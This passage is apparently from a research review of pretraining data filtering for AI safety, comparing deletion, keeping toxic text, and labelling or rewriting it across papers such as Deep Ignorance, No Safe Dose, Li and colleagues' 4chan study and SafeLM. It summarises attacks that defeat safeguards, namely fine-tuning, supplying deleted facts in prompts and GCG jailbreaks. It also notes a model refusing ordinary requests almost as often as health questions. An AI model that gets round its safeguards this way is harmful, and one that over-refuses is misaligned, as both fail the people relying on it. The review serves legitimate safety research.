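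A model doesn't need to remember a fact that it can read in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Claude wrote a question about each abstract, meant to be hard for a layperson without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were provided.

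An attacker with a search engine can exploit the same ability. *Deep Ignorance* partly answers this concern in a footnote, arguing that the model adds little if a person could easily find the dangerous text without it. The paper also shows that circuit breaking defends against this attack, because it disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and none of the tested defenses, alone or combined, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt.

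The lead author, O'Brien (2026), has since withdrawn much of the footnote's reassurance, writing that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". According to O'Brien, the footnote reflected the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien can program and could look up any fact about programming, yet still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. If agents can do the same for someone who already has the relevant papers, missing facts are only a small part of what an attacker lacks.

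A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage when the model runs on the company's own servers. The developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users. This partly answers the complaint about having to train two models, but it depends on the developer controlling what other users can put in a prompt.

### Reconstructing what the filter deleted

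A capable model might also work out the deleted facts from those that remain. One reader of O'Brien's posts argued that general physics and chemistry, together with news and fiction that mention weapons, may contain enough information to reconstruct what was removed. A developer can't remove the reasoning ability this would take without also making the model less useful.

How serious this is depends on the kind of knowledge. A model might deduce a general principle of engineering, but it can't deduce a measurement that depended on the details of a living organism, and WMDP-Bio includes questions about the results of particular experiments. Anthropic acknowledges that some sensitive capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

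Some evidence suggests that model size alone doesn't make filtering ineffective. Anthropic and AE Studio trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that the effect of deleting the sensitive module grew with size. Their method matched filtering at each size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* likewise concludes that deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents can work at scale. But Anthropic and AE Studio measured how well models predicted text, which is a poor test of whether a model could rediscover something after hours of reasoning. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

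Hacking may be a case of entangled knowledge, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good program. For the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

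*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), gives a sense of how much ability remained. On three new simulated networks, the model performed about as well as one of the leading closed models of June 2026. However, this isn't a clean test of filtering before pretraining, because the model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The base may have learned a good deal about hacking before Moonshot removed anything.

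### Unsafe images and the floor at zero

The argument for deletion also assumes that less unsafe material in training means less in the output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in text-to-image models. They classified 7.94 million training images with an automatic safety judge, which marked 1.2% as unsafe for reasons such as violence, nudity or hate. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on versions of the dataset with different shares of unsafe images, duplicating unsafe images to go above 1.2%.

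Each trained model generated 10,000 images. Of the prompts, 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they tried to elicit unsafe images, and 1,000 were safe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (original collection) | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

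With adversarial prompts, unsafe output rose with the unsafe share of the training data and then leveled off. About 1% of images from safe prompts were unsafe whatever the training data, so a developer who tested only ordinary use would have seen no benefit from filtering. Filtering didn't reduce image quality.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. A model trained on 7.94 million images, including all 96,000 unsafe ones, produced 20.6% unsafe output, while one trained on a million images, including the same 96,000, produced 26.2%. Training for twice as long at an unsafe share of 0.6% doubled the model's exposure to unsafe images but hardly changed the result. This suggests that a developer who collects more data has to keep filtering at the same rate but need not filter more strictly.

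In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, filtering the original collection reduced unsafe output on adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. They emphasize a larger drop of about ten percentage points, from 28.2% to 18.3%, but this compares the filtered data with the 5% version, in which they had duplicated unsafe examples.

Even with every image flagged as unsafe removed from the training data, 16.6% of the model's output was unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model only imitates its data. To test whether unsafe images missed by the filter explained this result, the researchers trained a model only on images that four independent judges all considered safe, which meant discarding another 14.7% of the filtered pool. Unsafe output was still 13.6%. Because the original collection was synthetic, they also trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs and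 other real web images, and unsafe output rose to 23.1%.

Some of the remaining unsafe output comes from the text encoder, a ready-made network that turns the prompt's words into numbers and that filtering the images couldn't affect. With no unsafe images in the training data, 14.7% of outputs were unsafe when the researchers used an encoder called CLIP, and 9.6% were unsafe when they used a version of CLIP trained to forget unsafe meanings. They attribute much of the rest to composition. A model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid from harmless pictures can combine them into a violent one. Language models can similarly produce unsafe answers after training on safe text, as SafeLM did.

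Later training also reduced the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive images that all four judges had labeled entirely safe. Unsafe output from the 0% model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase among the models trained on about 8 million images. The researchers suggest this may be because fine-tuning makes images more realistic, and more realistic models score as less safe. The 0% model was still the safest afterward, but its lead over the 9.6% model shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. A developer who measured safety only before fine-tuning would have substantially underestimated the 0% model's unsafe output.

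### Why knowledge may differ from toxicity

Fine-tuning on harmless text left the biology scores in *Deep Ignorance* flat, but fine-tuning on harmless pictures made the image models much less safe. Results on offensive language also give filtering less support. *Deep Ignorance* cites Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025), who filtered out toxic and other harmful text and then gave their models safety training. Some of the filtered models were worse at resisting certain adversarial prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. O'Brien and his colleagues ran further attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

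One hypothesis is that the effect of filtering depends on whether it targets knowledge or a propensity. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a developer can remove most of its sources. A propensity, such as a tendency to write insults or comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, and a model may need some understanding of harmful behavior to resist it. If this is right, filtering can build a robust safeguard against unwanted knowledge, but deleting toxic text may sometimes backfire.

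The researchers formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and they call it speculation. The image experiments fit it fairly well. Nudity and sexual content, which require specific visual knowledge, responded most strongly to the share of unsafe training images. Hate and self-harm, which depend more on the meaning of a scene, showed no significant relationship with that share. The hypothesis also suggests caution about extending the argument to other targets, such as texts about AI systems that misbehave. Deleting those texts should work roughly as it does for biology if they mainly teach techniques, but the results on toxicity are the better guide if they mainly encourage a tendency.

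### What would refute the view

The case for filtering out dangerous knowledge would fail if a model could recover what the filter removed without anyone supplying it. In one test of this, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. A harder test would ask a strong filtered model questions on the deleted subject and let it reason at length without a search tool. If it did nearly as well as an unfiltered model, deletion would offer little protection. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to settle this. They had no instruction training, and the researchers stopped training them at 550 billion tokens, when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the exam.

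The claim about durability would be wrong if the best attack on a filtered model needed no more data or training than the best attack on a model that had only learned to refuse. Rosati and colleagues have come closest to showing this, but only for one pair of models and a short attack.

The case for removing unsafe examples weakens if a filtered model is more toxic, or complies more often with harmful requests, than an unfiltered one after the same post-training. Maini, Li and their colleagues have already reported some cases of this.

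## The case for keeping unsafe examples and training the response later

Some researchers would leave unsafe text in the pretraining data and teach the model afterward how to respond to it. Jeff Wu made this argument in a 2021 blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning*. Suppose a developer removes every racist document, and a user then asks the model for an essay defending an overtly racist thesis. The model was still trained on many other essays and on text that uses the words in the thesis, so it may well be able to write this one. Removing the racist documents gave it no example of the right response to the request.

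Wu proposes treating pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior". Pretraining would include racist text, and fine-tuning would train the model to argue against the racist thesis. Wu compares this, "very imperfectly", to raising a child: parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it.

Fine-tuning takes more work than filtering because someone has to write or collect good responses, and the developer has to decide what a good response is. Wu thinks developers need to make that decision anyway. The behavior they want may hardly appear in ordinary web text, and people may disagree about what it should be. Filtering lets developers put off both problems.

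Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because a better model can infer the intent behind a racist essay even if it has never read a similar one. The image models that produced violent pictures after training on harmless ones show this kind of generalization. Wu expected fine-tuning to work better over time, because better models need fewer examples to learn the intended values. But they can probably learn bad behavior from fewer examples too, which would help anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for harm.

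*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites Wu's intuition and tests it, using medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model pretrained without medical documents learned this poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. But a model pretrained with individual medical tokens filtered out refused health questions twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered data, without refusing other requests notably more often.

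The researchers' explanation is that the second model only had to detect unfamiliar words. That cue isn't available for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of words that also appear in the model's harmless training data. Wu's argument therefore seems stronger for offensive language than for a technical subject with its own vocabulary.

### Chatbots that had no answer to abuse

A year before Wu's post, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem at Facebook AI Research in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. People are often abusive to chatbots. One study they cite found almost 30 times as much profanity in conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot as in conversations between people. A chatbot trained only on polite conversation has no example of how to answer an insult. Since these models often copied or agreed with what the user wrote, it might repeat the insult.

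Xu and colleagues pretrained small chatbots on Reddit conversations and tested two ways of handling the exchanges that a safety classifier flagged. For one chatbot, they deleted all the flagged exchanges, which left 70% of the data. For another, they deleted half and replaced the reply in the other half with one that changed the subject, for example to paddleboarding. They then fine-tuned both on polite conversation, adding more subject-changing replies for the second. A classifier flagged 6.8% of the first chatbot's responses to Reddit messages and 0.2% of the second's.

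The low figure depended on those extra replies in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the second chatbot on polite conversation alone, the classifier flagged 13.2% of its responses, about twice as many as for the filtered chatbot. This supports Wu's view that the last stage of training largely determines behavior. Abusive messages helped when they were paired with a better answer. The result doesn't show that abusive replies are useful training data, because the researchers had removed those from both datasets.

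Changing the subject is also an easy way to avoid being flagged. A larger version of the chatbot changed the subject in 66% of its responses to Reddit messages, but in only 0.2% of friendlier conversations. Human judges also reviewed responses in 180 conversations designed to provoke the chatbot. They found 55% of the original model's responses acceptable, compared with 75.6% after it was fine-tuned to change the subject. The figure was 87.2% when a separate classifier screened messages.

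Developers of larger models also kept toxic text, though not always for Wu's reason. DeepMind considered filtering toxic content out of the training data for its model Gopher but decided against it because filtering can introduce new biases, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Meta had a similar concern when it trained Llama 2, and it gave two further reasons in *Llama 2* (2023): an unfiltered model is more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and it needs fewer examples in safety tuning. For the second claim, Meta cited three earlier papers, including the one by Xu and colleagues.

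A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's English pretraining data as more likely toxic than not. Given prompts from ToxiGen, the base models produced toxic text 21–26% of the time, compared with 22–23% for Llama 1. Meta speculated that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than other models, and warned developers to deploy the models only after "significant safety tuning".

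### Superposition and entanglement

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Harvard tested whether toxic text makes later training easier, using models that differ only in how much of it was in their training data. Like advocates of filtering, they start from the premise that post-training bypasses unwanted behavior without removing what produces it, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If a model's representation of toxicity will survive post-training anyway, a developer may be better off making it as distinct as possible, so that later methods can suppress it precisely.

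The theory starts from the idea that a network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The further an activation lies along the toxicity direction, for example, the more strongly the network represents the text as toxic. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to each other, and a language model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. Some of the directions must therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition.

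Steering is less precise when the toxicity direction overlaps with the directions for other features. Suppose it has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal writing. If a developer shifts the activations by 10 units away from toxicity, they also shift them 8 units away from informality, and the model becomes more formal as well as less toxic. With a cosine of 0.1, the shift away from informality would be only 1 unit.

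Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. With the absolute value, opposite directions also count as fully entangled, because a shift toward one is a shift away from the other.

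Three directions spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If one is at right angles to the other two, its entanglement is 0, but the other two must lie along the same line, so their entanglement is 1. Making one concept more distinct can therefore make others less distinct. For any N directions in M dimensions, with N greater than M, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

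The researchers suspected that a network gives rare concepts less distinct directions, and they tested this in a very small transformer, the type of network used for language models. They trained it on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for choosing the next symbol from the current one. With four symbols, one chain might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. Each chain produces four sequences, depending on where it starts, and the researchers treated each sequence as a concept. The network therefore had to represent 12 concepts in four dimensions, for which the formula gives a minimum of 0.43.

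They then varied the share of training data that came from one chain and trained the network ten times on each mixture. When the share was small, that chain's sequences were more entangled than the others. As the share grew, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8.

This suggests that removing nearly all toxic text could leave a model with a toxicity direction that is hard to separate from other concepts. But in the toy network, more data only made the rare sequences as distinct as the common ones, so the result doesn't show that a concept keeps getting more distinct as its share of the data grows.

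### Pretraining on 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the amount of 4chan text so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The total therefore ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

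Every model trained on the same amount of C4, so none could have done worse because it had less clean text. But adding more 4chan text also made training longer. To check whether this affected general ability, the researchers compared models at the same number of tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy rose slightly, from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%.

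The researchers next looked for changes in how the models represented toxicity. For each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, they trained a probe to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen sentences. The average probe was more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The difference was small, but the 25% model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and those heads matter most for steering. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it.

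Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B, and probe accuracy is only indirect evidence about it. A probe can separate toxic from harmless text very well along a direction that still overlaps with the direction for another feature, such as slang.

### Steering the trained models

The researchers steered the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads at each token the model generates. They intervened on 30 heads and tested three strengths. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. They also measured the models' loss on ordinary web text. Loss rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text.

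| Pretraining data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
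| 10% 4chan, prompt asking for respectful text | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became much less toxic than the clean model, and its loss hardly rose. A prompt asking for respectful text was enough alone to make the 4chan model the less toxic of the two. The weakly steered 4chan model also scored lower on toxicity than two models that Li and colleagues pretrained with toxicity labels in the text.

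Strong steering gives the most dramatic scores, but comparing the two models at that strength isn't fair because the 4chan model's loss was 3.23 and the clean model's was 2.88. The 4chan model therefore gave the correct next token about 30% less probability on average. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering, whose losses were 2.85 and 2.88. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

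With weak steering, the 4chan model had an advantage on both tests. It roughly matched the clean model's medium-steering score on RealToxicityPrompts, with a lower loss, and did much better on ToxiGen. The size of the benefit in these experiments depends heavily on the test and on how much fluency the developer will give up.

Li and colleagues found that toxicity on ToxiGen after steering fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased to about 10%, then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. They call 10% a sweet spot for models and datasets of this size and advise developers to find the best share for their own.

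Their explanation doesn't easily account for the rise after 10%. The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text increased, so if only a clearer representation mattered, steering should have kept improving too. But more 4chan text also makes the model more likely to write toxic text, and beyond some point this may outweigh the benefit of a clearer representation.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and attacks

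Most developers rely more on fine-tuning and preference training than on steering, so the results for the first two methods matter more in practice. For supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used general instruction data, and for preference training, they used direct preference optimization. The scores are for ToxiGen prompts.

| Share of 4chan text | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
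|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 |

With supervised fine-tuning, adding 4chan text lowered toxicity by less than two points. With preference training, it lowered toxicity by up to 12 points, and the RealToxicityPrompts score fell from 29.67 with no 4chan text to 13.02 with 10%. Loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for keeping toxic text, because toxicity fell on both tests and fluency barely declined.

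The difference between the two methods may arise because supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to imitate, while preference training also makes rejected answers less likely. A model with a distinct representation of toxicity may generalize better from those rejections. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's fluency more than the clean model's, and a less coherent model may produce fewer answers that count as harmful.

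### Is toxicity what made the difference?

Besides being more toxic, 4chan posts are shorter, less formal and more argumentative than C4 pages, and they use slang that filtered web pages rarely contain. Training on them may have helped the model represent this style, and steering it away from the style would also lower its toxicity score. A useful control would train a model on the same amount of harmless forum chat instead. If that model were just as easy to detoxify, the benefit would not depend on the added text being toxic.

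Li and colleagues also used large doses of toxic text. Their lowest was 5%, from a forum chosen for being extreme, while toxic text makes up only a few percent of ordinary web collections. Most developers are choosing between filtering out this small share and leaving it in, so the results bear more on whether to add toxic text than on whether to stop removing it.

Research on steering partly supports their explanation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that no steering method can work for a concept the model does not yet represent, and that simple steering works when the concept's direction lines up well with the model's output. But strong steering more than halved the clean model's toxicity, so that model must already have represented toxicity to some degree. C4 still contains some hostile text, along with news and novels that describe hostility. It is still unclear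 how much a more distinct representation helps.

A larger model could need either more or less extra toxic text than a smaller one. It has more dimensions, so its concepts may be less crowded, and it trains on so much text that even a tiny toxic share amounts to billions of tokens. Both would reduce the need for extra toxic text. But a larger model also learns more concepts, which have to share the added dimensions.

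### Later experiments

The closest recent test, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), varied what a model trained on just before post-training. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages, and another got safety text, which combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same preference training on general data.

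After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy. The largest difference was on a set of unsafe requests from the XSTest benchmark, where the drops were 51.9 and 35.7 points. The result also held for another model, Pythia-1B. A developer who tested the copies only after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

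Another copy trained on general text about values and rules for AI models, which gave it little or no protection. The safety text showed a specific harm together with a correction, so this experiment is closer to Xu and colleagues' work with chatbots than to Li and colleagues' work with raw forum posts. The experiment supports keeping harmful material with a response attached.

The safety text protected refusals only if it came last. It amounted to about 1% of the earlier training in the main experiment, and the effect almost disappeared when it amounted to a few hundredths of a percent. If the effect depends on this proportion, not the absolute amount, a developer with 20 trillion tokens of pretraining data would need about 200 billion tokens of safety text.

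*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* also gives some support for keeping harmful material. Under standard sampling, base models trained entirely on safe text were less safe than models that switched partway through training to data containing treated harmful material. But the treatment included rewriting the harmful text and adding refusals, so the experiment provides little evidence about raw toxic text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related pattern for texts about misbehaving AI systems, where adding accounts of good behavior helped more than filtering alone.

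Other researchers have found advantages in reducing toxicity before post-training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. In the best case, its models were about a third as toxic as those trained with methods such as direct preference optimization. This result is evidence against relying on post-training alone, but is compatible with Li and colleagues' narrower finding that preference training works better on a model that has trained on more toxic text.

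Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue that later training cannot completely suppress the toxicity a model has learned, so they rewrite toxic passages before training. Earlier results support this. Gehman and colleagues found that some prompts could still elicit toxic text from GPT-2 even after further training on non-toxic text had made it less toxic. They suggested that the model may have memorized toxic examples, or that such examples affect the model more strongly in training and are harder to unlearn.

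In Li and colleagues' experiments, too, the models were still fairly toxic after preference training, with ToxiGen scores of about 27 at best. Only strong steering brought the score close to zero, and it made the models' output much less fluent.

This approach also depends on the later safeguard staying in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave steering off. Without steering, the model pretrained on toxic text scores 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.15 for one trained on clean data. Preference training is harder to remove because it changes the model's parameters, but further fine-tuning can still undo it. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their detoxified models on harmful data, so their results don't show whether a model pretrained on toxic text would keep its advantage after such fine-tuning.

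## The case for keeping unsafe examples with labels or rewriting them

Some researchers would keep harmful material in the pretraining data but label it or rewrite it to show that it is harmful, so that developers depend less on later safeguards. For example, a developer can put a tag before an insult to mark it as toxic, or rewrite the page to explain why the insult does damage. If this works, the model learns to tell harmful text from harmless text without learning to treat harmful text as a normal way to continue a passage.

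Korbak and colleagues want developers to apply human preferences during pretraining while leaving text that violates those preferences in the data. They think filtering discards scarce text and makes the data less diverse, which can weaken a model's robustness and amplify social biases. They also doubt that fine-tuning can undo what a model has learned, because large models are slow to forget their training data.

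### Six training methods compared

To test this, they trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch using six methods: ordinary pretraining, filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Filtering left fewer documents, so the filtered model went through them more than once to reach that total.

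The researchers repeated the comparison for three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, as scored by a classifier called Detoxify; personal information, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers; and Python code that breaks the PEP 8 style guide. The style violations are harmless but easy to measure exactly.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model generate 4,096 samples without a prompt and averaged the samples' toxicity scores. They also fine-tuned each model on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark to measure its general ability.

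| Training method | Toxicity of samples | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 0.0141 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 0.0011 | 71.4 |
| Filtering | second lowest | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | much lower than ordinary | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | slightly lower than ordinary | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | slightly lower than ordinary | 58.2 |

A randomly initialized model averaged 53.4 on the same tasks, so reward-weighted regression lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training reduced toxicity to about a thirteenth of the ordinary level with little loss of ability.

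Filtering was still competitive with conditional training. Its GLUE average was only 0.4 points lower, which is within the variation between runs, and it was better at avoiding style violations in Python. Its clearest drawback was on personal information and Python style, where its models' predictions moved further from those of a much larger reference model than any other method's did. Even there the evidence is mixed, because filtering was the only method to match ordinary pretraining on one of the two scores in a test of writing working programs.

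Conditional training probably did best overall because it uses all the text. As with the falls in the corridor example, the model can learn from toxic sentences without imitating them when asked for "good" text.

Reward-weighted regression also uses all the text, but its settings could only weakly discourage toxicity. The reward ranged from −1 for a certainly toxic sentence to 0 for a clean one, and β was 1, so the most toxic sentences still had a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for the cleanest.

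After tuning, the researchers set the threshold between "good" and "bad" text at a toxicity score of 0.00056, which was so strict that "bad" meant something closer to "not completely clean" than to "toxic".

Another language model, InstructGPT, then wrote prompts meant to provoke offensive text over ten rounds, building on the prompts that had worked best so far. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the conditional model and 0.008 for the one against the unlikelihood model. The unlikelihood model was easily the most robust on toxicity but did very badly on a test of understanding passages. With every method, the attacks were still getting more effective in the tenth round.

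Introducing the markers late worked less well. For personal information, the violation rate was 0.0013 per character with markers from the start of training, 0.0018 with markers from the halfway point, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. That last tenth is still far more data than most developers use for fine-tuning.

All of these were small base models with no refusal training, so the results show what a model writes by default, but not how an assistant built on it would respond to a harmful request.

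### Labels in plain English

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) used ordinary sentences as labels and trained larger models, with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. About 4.1% of samples scored 0.5 or higher, and they put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." in front of 90% of these. They put a non-toxic equivalent in front of 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1 and left the rest unlabeled. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data, replacing the toxic samples with clean ones so that every model had the same amount of data.

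On average across the four main models, filtering lowered toxicity probability by 17%. The sentence labels lowered it by 61%, to 0.14, when the prompt began with the non-toxic label. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 19.6% with filtering and 69.5% with the labels.

Most of the benefit depended on the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was roughly 7%, about 54 percentage points smaller than with the label and less than filtering achieved. This is a little surprising, because only about 0.6% of the unlabeled training text was toxic. If the model had learned to write toxic text only after a toxic label, it should have behaved much like the filtered model when given no label. Apparently, some of what it learned from labeled toxic text carried over to unlabeled prompts.

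Coarse labels worked better than precise ones. In another version, the researchers labeled every clean sample 0.1 and every toxic sample 0.5. On one of the smaller models, this lowered toxicity probability by 36%, while labeling each sample with its exact score lowered it by only 7%.

Filtering did not make models worse at detecting offensive text when Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the deleted samples, although they had expected it to. Detection improved by 2.5% on average with filtering and by 1.3% with sentence labels. At 8.3 billion parameters, labeling did slightly better, improving detection by 12.7% compared with 11.5% for filtering. Detection fell by 8% when the researchers filtered out whole documents without replacing them. A developer who can find clean replacement text may therefore lose less of a model's ability to detect offensive text than supporters of labeling fear.

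### Rewriting the web for SafeLM

Labels leave the harmful text unchanged. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* to produce SafeLM, a family of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens.

The researchers first had a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller classifier each score web pages from 0 to 5. They used the higher score to miss fewer unsafe pages. A page with nothing inappropriate gets 0, mild profanity or a casual mention of a stressful topic gets 1, a stereotype or a brief mention of self-harm gets 3, and hate speech or instructions for a crime get 5.

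Another language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe if read alone. This produced about 100 billion tokens. In one example, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was. The paper prints only the opening of the conversation, which doesn't mention the town or the year.

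The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They then turned these dialogues into short articles about the ethical point, and they call these articles moral education data.

They also inserted a special tag at random positions in unsafe passages, so that the tags made up 5% of the passages' length. The tags make possible a decoding method called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam considers several continuations and computes the probability that the next token after each would be the tag. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most likely of the remaining continuations.

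### What filtering alone achieved

The SafeLM base model complied with 11% of harmful prompts, while an ordinarily pretrained base model complied with 44%. After post-training that included refusals, both rates were close to zero. The difference returned when Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after math fine-tuning |
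|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education data | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than training on unfiltered data did. The researchers attribute this to the model never learning how to respond to unsafe patterns it hasn't seen. But their filter was unusually strict. It kept only score-0 pages, which excludes pages with a single "damn" as well as hate speech, so the result is weak evidence about filters that delete only the worst material. The five-point difference between single models could also be partly due to chance.

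Rewriting lowered the rate by about 10 points from the filtered level, and adding refusal dialogues and moral education data lowered it by almost 14 more. The second step resembles Wu's proposal to train the right response directly, except that the training happens earlier. Because each row of the table adds to the one before, the table can't show how well refusal dialogues would work alongside unfiltered text, or without the rewritten pages.

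The tags had to be present in pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the math training was about 30%.

None of the changes had much effect on general ability, and average scores on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. The experiment also gives little sign that training only on safe pages loses factual knowledge, a risk Maini and colleagues warn about. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the unfiltered model scored 35.2%, the filtered one 34.6% and the one trained with rewritten pages 33.0%.

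### When to introduce the treated data

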